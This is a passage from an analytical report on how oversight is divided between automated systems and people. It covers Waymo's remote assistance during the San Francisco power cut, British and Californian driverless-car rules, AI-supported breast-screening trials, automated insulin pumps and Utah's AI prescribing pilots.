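Markey's office was also concerned about delays in the connection. Waymo reported an average delay of 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce. The extra tenth of a second makes little difference when a car has stopped to wait for an answer, but it matters more for remote driving, which Tesla permits at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla gave no figure for its delays.

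A wrong answer from remote assistance is a more serious danger. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

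The review formula assumed that a reviewer never changes a correct action to a wrong one, but here the car had already made the right choice when it queried the agent, and the agent's answer reversed it. Waymo had told Markey's office that its software can reject an agent's suggestion. In this case it did not, perhaps because the agent was answering the question on which the software was uncertain. A safer rule would require more than a single "No" to set the car moving while its cameras still show flashing lights, because waiting needlessly behind a bus causes a minute's delay, while passing one wrongly could kill a child.

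Remote staff can do even less in a sudden emergency. A Waymo car hit a student on a street in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The remote agent then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, but the NTSB reports no action by the agent before the collision. A driverless car has no human backup for hazards that develop in a second or two, so its software and domain have to be good enough without one.

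### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits at the junction until somebody answers.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that the first traffic signals failed around noon and that its cars coped for some hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the normal volume, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.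 Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

City officials gave a harsher account of the evening. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It said more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars. According to the California State Assembly, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were once on hold for 53 minutes.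 The mayor eventually phoned the company's chief executive.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and handled most of the junctions well. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

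A good system can fail abruptly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose ten agents are free and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 25, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. One agent for 43 cars may be enough when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but a power cut leaves hundreds of them needing help at once.

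A queue also makes a question less worth asking, because the cost c in the review formula includes the delay to everyone behind the car waiting at a junction, which grows with the backlog. The cars should therefore have asked less readily as the staff fell behind, and accepted a slightly higher chance of error at each junction. But Waymo had set the rules for asking during its early deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", when its fleet was much smaller, and had not yet adapted them to the larger fleet.

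Waymo has since made two main changes. Staff can mark a region as without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also now triggers an internal alert. The company told city supervisors that it had improved training for the staff who answer its emergency line and introduced a way to rank urgent problems, but it would not tell them when it would have more capacity to respond.

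These changes should work in another power cut. They may help less in an earthquake or a flood, which would produce different questions, and a failure of the mobile network could cut the cars off from staff. According to Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might have required moving particular cars first, which is hard if staff deal with each car separately. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that the episode showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). One way to do this would be to make staffing part of the operational design domain, so that a company would have to state how many simultaneous requests it can answer and take cars off the road before it reaches that number.

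California's new rules partly address this. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence, which can be foreign. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and clear their cars from an area within two minutes when local officials order it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can now clear a whole area at once, whereas in December emergency crews moved at least two cars themselves and dispatchers had to phone the company about others. Neither time limit applies to the questions the cars send.

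### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Britain sets out who makes this decision more clearly than most countries. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can travel "safely and legally" with nobody controlling or monitoring it. The authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle can do this. "Safely" means to an "acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary proposes the principles for judging safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

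The Department for Transport published the draft principles in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft sets the safety standard at the minimum the Act allows, that of a careful and competent driver. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody could define or measure anything higher. The department also argued that a stricter standard would delay the introduction of cars that might save lives.

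The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain will not have enough driverless miles for a statistically sound test for some time, and crash figures are available only after the decision to authorise. The draft instead lists ten kinds of behaviour that examiners can test, including anticipating hazards, responding to emergency services and staying within the limits of the design. This is practical, but it leaves the tolerated number of deaths unstated, and examiners learn very little from a week of good driving about events that happen once in ten million miles.

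The Act also divides the liability. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", which must make sure that the vehicle keeps meeting the test. If nobody in the car is ready to drive, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the journey, so an operator in Waymo's position would have had a legal duty to deal with the backlog. A person in the car who is ready to drive is the "user-in-charge" and is not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives itself.

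This immunity ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out. The Act does not specify that time in seconds, but requires it to be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The user-in-charge keeps the immunity if the car then fails to deal safely with the lack of a response, which its authorisation requires it to do. The user is still responsible for unpaid tolls, for where the car is parked after getting out, and for setting off in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must compensate victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

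These provisions should prevent many moral crumple zones, because they match a person's liability to what that person could have done. They would not have protected Vasquez, because a car does not count as travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A safety driver therefore remains an ordinary driver in law, as does anyone using a level 2 system. The evidence suggests that these people have the job that is hardest to do well.

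As of June 2026 the provisions on authorisation and immunity were not in force, but that month a UNECE forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. Supporters included the European Union, China, Japan, Britain and the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, monitor their cars after sale, and show that the cars perform at least as well as a competent human driver. It says the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, whereas the Department for Transport had expected early 2027. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the regulations as the start of an evolving framework, not a final validation of the technology.

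In the United States, the states decide who may operate driverless cars, and the federal government collects crash reports and oversees recalls. Before a company may test an ordinary car without a safety driver, California requires it to complete 50,000 miles of testing with one and submit a structured argument that the car is safe. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice carries no set penalty, so it mainly serves to inform the DMV, which can then restrict the company.

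The crash record so far is encouraging. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. It also found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury.

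The department notes that these results come from one company in another country. They also compare Waymo with drivers in general, while the legal standard is a careful and competent driver. If careful drivers have half as many serious crashes as the average driver, an 85 per cent reduction from the average is a 70 per cent reduction from the careful driver's rate, and if they have a fifth as many, it is only 25 per cent. The studies are even weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is fewer than one over Waymo's 56.7 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident of beating that rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death.

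Crash rates also leave out the harm that stopped driverless cars cause, such as the 40-minute delay to the ambulance in San Francisco. California now requires companies to report "immobilizations", but a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. About 63 of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut would count. Waymo disclosed the full number voluntarily, but it still treats the same figures in its quarterly reports as confidential.

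## Breast-cancer screening: a risk score decides how many radiologists look

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read by radiologists with or without help from AI. The AI mainly decided whether one radiologist or two should read each scan. Random assignment makes this a fairer test than those of self-driving car companies, which compare their crash rates with an estimate of how human drivers would have done on the same roads.

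Most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists examine every mammogram (breast X-ray). If either radiologist sees something suspicious, the decision whether to recall the woman for further tests is usually made in a joint discussion, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis which found that a second reader detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for roughly every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

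### One reader or two

The Swedish trial, called MASAI, enrolled women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans with scores of 8 or more, but radiologists first looked at each scan without the marks. If the software produced no score, two radiologists read the scan, as usual.

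Radiologists, not the program, decided whether to recall or clear each woman, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. The researchers instructed them to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1 per cent, except for obvious false alarms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the radiologists recalled only 39 per cent of this group, so they clearly felt free to disagree with the score.

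The researchers set the cut-off at 10 because 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers had received that score in earlier studies of the same software. The software's calibration also affected how many scans got a second reader. It was supposed to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2 per cent scored 10 in the trial, so there were about 1,500 fewer second readings than if a full tenth had done so.

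The cut-off is an escalation threshold, set where a second reading stops being worth a radiologist's time. Lowering it to 9 would send roughly another tenth of scans to a second reader and cut the saving in readings from 44 per cent to about 40, but would probably find few extra cancers. If nine in ten of the cancers found are in scans that score 10, and a second reader always adds a tenth to what one reader finds, second readers in the AI group would account for about 28 cancers among 3,800 high-risk scans, or one for every 140 readings. On the same assumptions, giving all the other scans a second reader would take about 49,000 readings and find three or four cancers, or one for every 14,000.

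The researchers also fixed in advance how much harm they would tolerate. At a safety check after 80,000 women, screening had to have found more than three cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. The programme normally found five, according to Healthcare in Europe, so the AI group could have missed nearly 80 cancers among its 40,000 women and still passed. A stricter limit allowed the AI group at most 20 per cent more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear scan and the next one due.

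The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the trial and waived written consent. Women received information with their invitations and could opt out when they came for screening, which 172 of them did.

### What the trial found

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
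| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and these were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue.

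In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the 20 per cent limit, so the AI group passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12 per cent difference as a reduction.

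Adding the third and last rows of the table gives 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Two random groups of this size should have had about the same number. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Chance may explain part of the remaining difference of 65. Some of those 65 cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

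The same uncertainty affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, but detecting a harmless cancer counts as a success. The next screening round should help reduce this uncertainty, because the AI group ought to have fewer cancers left to find. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

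### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

MASAI involved 16 radiologists, one reading centre and one make of X-ray machine. The German study PRAIM was broader, with 119 radiologists, 12 sites, five makes of machine and 461,818 women. Two radiologists still read every scan. Software from the company Vara tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, it showed an alert, called the "safety net", only if a radiologist had already judged the scan clear.

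Each radiologist decided, scan by scan, whether to use the AI-supported viewer, so the study did not assign women at random. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that some radiologists used the AI viewer to go quickly through the scans tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which had a better zoom and made it easier to discuss doubtful scans with colleagues. The harder scans therefore tended to end up in the comparison group.

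The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After weighting, they were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6 per cent with a 95 per cent interval from 5.7 to 30.8. More than half of the difference comes from the correction. The correction held up in several tests, but MASAI is stronger evidence that AI caused the improvement. PRAIM's main contribution is to suggest that the benefit extends to ordinary clinics with varied equipment. It also shows a drawback of leaving the choice to individual users, who may choose for convenience and so make it harder to learn whether the system works.

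The safety net gives more direct evidence. Its alert appeared for 2,233 scans that a radiologist had passed as clear. The radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and further tests found cancer in 204 women. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also right.

### Bad advice and ignored advice

A single reader is a useful check on the AI only if they can recognise its mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

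This is strong evidence of automation bias, but it probably overstates the size of the effect. Every scan came with a suggestion, so it is unknown how many of those 12 scans the radiologists would have misjudged without one. They also had to choose among several categories of suspicion, which is harder than deciding whether to recall a woman.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found roughly the opposite problem in an experiment on chest X-rays, also published in 2023. AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, although information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, when both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, cases would usually be better handled by either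 the AI or a radiologist alone than by a radiologist with AI help.

The two results are compatible, because a radiologist who cannot tell when the AI is right may follow bad advice and ignore good advice. Later studies support both concerns. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63 per cent without AI. The very experienced readers' ratings did not change, but each group had only 30 such readings.

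Training in how AI works may not be enough. Sánchez reports a trial in which physicians with such training still followed wrong advice from a model. In another, physicians scored 76 per cent on written cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, although the model alone scored 92 per cent.

MASAI partly counters Agarwal's pessimism, since radiologists working with AI did better than pairs of radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists with AI did better than the AI would have done by itself. Its designers also tried to make use of bias by displaying the risk score, so that radiologists would be slower to recall women with low scores and more alert when the score was high. This works as long as the score is right. PRAIM's safety net is more cautious, because the radiologist forms a judgement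 before the alert appears.

A radiologist who read only from the low-risk list would also see very few cancers, about three or four in 5,000 scans a year on the assumptions used above for the cut-off. Bainbridge thought people could not sustain this kind of watching, and skill may fade too. In one colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, though other changes over the same period could have contributed to the fall. A screening programme can reduce the risk by having every radiologist read high-risk scans as well.

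### Whether some scans need a reader at all

If a radiologist finds so few cancers on the low-risk list, a programme might let the software clear those scans alone. A Spanish study of 31,301 women tested this with the version of Transpara used in MASAI, Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists read only scans with scores above 7, according to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*. Their workload fell by 64 per cent, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent, or about seven more women recalled for each additional cancer detected.

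Other evidence comes from applying a cut-off to scans that radiologists had already read. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which a cut-off would have reduced human reading by about 70 per cent and missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the 57 per cent of scans tagged normal in PRAIM, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 per cent lower.

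The PRAIM calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found, and they may have looked less carefully at scans with a "normal" tag. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 such scans in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group (0.23 per 1,000). The gap might be due to chance or to differences between the women, but the tag could also have led radiologists to overlook cancers they would otherwise have seen. If so, the calculation understates how many cancers a programme would miss by leaving the scans unread.

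An average can also hide a serious failure in one group of women. Suppose a programme screens a million women, 6,000 of whom have a detectable cancer, and its software clears some scans without a radiologist reading them. If the software wrongly clears 2 per cent of the cancers, it misses 120. If it wrongly clears 20 per cent in one group of 100,000 women with the same cancer rate, it misses 120 cancers in that group rather than 12. The share of all cancers missed still rises only to 3.8 per cent, and a large improvement among the other women could hide that rise.

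MASAI could not have revealed such a failure among ethnic groups because it did not record ethnicity, although up to 35 per cent of the women in its target population had an immigrant background. It did record cancer types, and the AI group had 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, against 40 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance. Still, a radiologist read every scan in MASAI, and a woman whose cancer the software wrongly cleared would not have that protection if nobody read her scan.

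Regular spot checks would help. In the example, radiologists could read a random 5 per cent of the cleared scans, including 3,000 from the affected group. If they recognised every cancer, they would find about six in that group, compared with fewer than one if the failure rate were 2 per cent. PRAIM's radiologists spent 39 seconds on average on a scan tagged normal, so at that pace all 30,000 checks would take about 325 hours. The programme would also have to record each woman's group.

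Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Germany's programme follows a binding national guideline, and two radiologists read every scan. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading may replace this arrangement, after an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal implications. The Spanish researchers also called for work on the legal and safety questions. According to ecancer, Jessie Gommers, the first author of MASAI's final results, said the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

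For now, the larger experiments keep a person involved. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial that plans to enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites and is testing AI as a replacement for the second reader only. A risk score can also be a reason to do more imaging. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a trial among women with clear mammograms whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. A mistakenly high score in that trial leads to an unnecessary scan, but a mistakenly low score could delay a woman's treatment by two years if no radiologist reads her mammogram.

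The public body that sets the screening guideline should therefore decide whether scans can go unread. A vendor knows the software best but gains from promising larger savings, and a hospital short of radiologists has a similar reason to accept a loose cut-off. The guideline body could state in advance how many missed cancers it will tolerate, as MASAI's researchers did with interval cancers, and require programmes to tell women when no person will look at their scans. It would also have to decide when its approval expires, because the software changes. PRAIM's software was updated ten times in 20 months, and the AI models behind the scores changed three times.

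## Insulin pumps and AI prescribing: patients, doctors and regulators share the settings

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear an automated insulin pump and choose its target glucose level, which gives them some control over the risks the pump poses to their health. A woman at a screening clinic, by contrast, does not choose the risk score at which a second radiologist reads her scan.

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, while too much can cause confusion, a seizure or unconsciousness within hours. Doctors call an episode of low glucose "severe" if the person needs someone else's help to recover. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which followed 1,441 people and reported in 1993, intensive treatment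 cut the risk of developing eye disease by 76 per cent but roughly tripled the rate of severe lows. Better devices have since reduced this trade-off but not removed it. A bus driver may reasonably want a higher glucose target than a woman planning a pregnancy.

### How the pump works and who sets what

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and sends the reading to the pump. An algorithm predicts where glucose will be in half an hour or an hour, then raises, lowers or pauses the flow of insulin. If glucose is 130 mg/dL but falling fast enough to reach 65 within half an hour, the pump cuts the dose while the reading is still in the healthy range. It can make 288 decisions a day, many of them while its user is asleep. Most users still have to enter their meals, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it.

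The manufacturer designs the algorithm and proposes a range of glucose targets, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the device with that range. A clinician prescribes the starting settings, which include the background flow of insulin and the amount of carbohydrate that one unit covers. The patient then picks a target. Omnipod 5 offers 110 to 150 mg/dL in steps of 10, and Medtronic's MiniMed 780G offers 100, 110 or 120. Neither pump allows a target of 90, even for a patient who would accept more episodes of low blood glucose in return.

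When sensor readings stop, the pump can no longer predict glucose levels. After 20 minutes without readings, Omnipod 5 enters a limited mode and delivers insulin at the background rate in its manual programme or the rate it has learned, whichever is lower. This errs towards high glucose, which is usually safer than low glucose for a few hours. The 780G delivers insulin at a steady rate for up to four hours before it returns to manual mode.

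Frequent handovers can lead people to stop using automation. Rayhan Lal and colleagues at Stanford followed 79 users of Medtronic's earlier 670G and reported in 2019 that a third had stopped using its automatic mode within a year, mostly because of trouble with the sensor.

The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, removes most of the settings. The user enters a body weight, and the algorithm sets the doses and keeps adjusting them. At meals the user tells the pump whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, larger or smaller, instead of counting grams. Neither the patient nor the clinician can change the insulin rates or order a dose of a particular size. The patient can still choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, and so keeps some say over risk but not over how the pump reaches the target. That suits people who find carbohydrate counting difficult and clinics with few specialists.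 It is less suited to an experienced user who knows exactly how her body responds to a long run. She may also lose track of her own doses, so the iLet produces a report with backup doses in case it fails.

### What the trials can show

Researchers usually measure time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months. The table gives the main results of three randomised trials, with differences in percentage points.

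| | Tandem Control-IQ | MiniMed 780G | iLet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's choice of target | Fixed range, with sleep and exercise modes | A number | Lower, usual or higher |
| Participants | 168, aged 14 to 71 | 82 adults with high HbA1c | 326, aged 6 to 79 |
| Length | 6 months | 6 months | 13 weeks |
| Comparison group | Pump and sensor | Injections and sensor | Usual treatment and sensor |
| Time in range | 11 points higher | 28 points higher | 11 points higher |
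| HbA1c | 0.33 points lower | 1.42 points lower | 0.5 points lower |
| Severe lows | None in either group | None in either group | 17.7 per 100 person-years, against 10.8 |

Sue Brown and colleagues published the Control-IQ trial in 2019. Pratik Choudhary and colleagues published the 780G trial in 2022, and the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published its iLet trial the same year. The table doesn't show that a numerical target works best, because the trials differed in their volunteers and comparison groups. The 780G volunteers started with an average HbA1c of about 9 per cent and had been injecting by hand, so they had the most room to improve. The iLet volunteers started at 7.9 per cent, and some people in the comparison group already had automated pumps.

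The rates of severe lows in the iLet trial correspond to about ten events among 219 people and three among 107. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the trial was too short to rule out a real increase.

All three trials compared an automated system with older treatment. None gave everyone the same pump and randomly varied who chose the target. To test the division of settings, researchers could let half the patients choose freely and give the other half a target chosen by a clinician, then compare lows, HbA1c and how many people kept the automation on. Manufacturers' records show better control among 780G users on the lowest target, but those users may also be the most attentive, and they may have chosen that target because they rarely had lows.

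### Patients who set their own bounds

Some patients built their own automated insulin systems rather than wait for a manufacturer to offer what they wanted. In 2015 Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand published OpenAPS, a design for connecting an existing pump and sensor to a small computer that ran their own algorithm. Other volunteers built phone apps such as Loop and AndroidAPS. Users of these systems can choose lower glucose targets than most commercial pumps permit and decide how aggressively the algorithm responds. Adults who build a system for themselves set the bounds, accept the risk and watch for trouble.

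AndroidAPS requires new users to complete a series of tasks before it unlocks full automation. The volunteers who develop it chose to loosen its restrictions in stages, although no regulator required this.

In a 2022 trial, Mercedes Burnside and colleagues randomly assigned 97 children and adults in New Zealand to an open-source system or to a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, time in the target glucose range was 14 percentage points higher with the open-source system, and neither group had any severe low blood sugar. A research team supported the volunteers, so the trial tested the algorithm more than the risks of assembling a system alone. In 2019 the FDA warned patients about unauthorised systems after one gave a user too much insulin in response to repeated false high glucose readings.

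The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of one of these apps, in 2023. Patients who had accepted the risk of using an unapproved app helped produce the evidence for that decision.

The case for letting patients choose is strong because the same person is harmed whether the pump gives too much insulin or too little. It is weaker when a parent chooses for a small child, or when the patient drives, since severe low blood sugar on a motorway endangers other people. A regulator's minimum glucose target makes more sense in those cases than for an adult at home, but a pump applies the same minimum in all of them.

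### Utah lets software prescribe

In 2026 Utah began testing AI systems that prescribe medicines, which the law normally allows only licensed professionals to do. Patients in these tests have less influence over risk than pump users do. They can decline to take part or ask for a human doctor, but they don't choose how cautious the software is.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the office and the agency must approve them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

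Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks a national prescription database for a newer dose. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, the system approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. Otherwise, it refers the request to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 permitted drugs, none of them controlled substances.

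Nolla Health's system goes further by starting treatment. Since October 2026 it has assessed acne in adults from facial photographs and structured questions. It can select only from approved treatments such as tretinoin and azelaic acid creams, and it may not prescribe pills. It must block or escalate severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

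Both pilots loosen oversight in stages, as does a third, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines.

| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals | Legion: psychiatric renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves before issue | First 100 patients | Originally the first 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
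| Doctor checks a sample | Weekly | 5 to 10 per cent, monthly | Monthly |
| Agreement needed to advance | At least 95 per cent | No figure in the agreement | Over 98 per cent, then over 99 |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes approval by one doctor in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. In its own answers, the state requires two independent doctors at first, and later a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent. It also makes advancement depend on "hundreds of cases", although the first stage covers only 100 patients. The public needs one settled version to judge whether Nolla has kept to it.

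### What a hundred good prescriptions prove

If doctors find no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If they find none in 500, the upper bound falls to 0.6 per cent. That level of assurance may be enough for acne cream, since the most likely harm is sore skin and the patient can stop using it. The limits on what Nolla may prescribe therefore do more for safety than the number of reviews.

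Doctronic's original threshold was harder to defend. It was 250 patients across 192 drugs, little more than one patient per drug, so the system could have advanced without a doctor ever checking how it handled the most dangerous ones. The state has since required 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines and removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. This is an improvement, but 250 faultless renewals still allow an error rate of up to 1.2 per cent, which is far more worrying for a blood thinner than for an antihistamine. The office's stated rule is to require more evidence as the risk rises, which implies that the threshold should differ between groups.

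Agreement with doctors is also an uncertain measure of safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, based on a small sample reviewed by the company's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of the renewal recommendations. When the AI declined to renew, doctors agreed 69 per cent of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

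If those shares apply to all the cases, the AI matched the first doctor about 85 per cent of the time. A program that approved every request would have matched about 74 per cent, so the AI's questions helped, but by less than the headline figure of 91 per cent suggests. Legion's agreement requires more than 98 per cent in the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, so neither 91 nor 97 per cent would be enough. This standard may be too strict a test of the software, because the doctors often disagreed with each other. It also gives a company's own reviewers a reason to agree with the AI. Independent reviewers who record their decisions before seeing the AI's would provide better evidence, and the state has started an independent review of Doctronic's results.

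Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom the AI turns away needlessly. But the extra approvals would be in cases that the old version left to a doctor, so the old version's record would not show whether the new version handles them safely.

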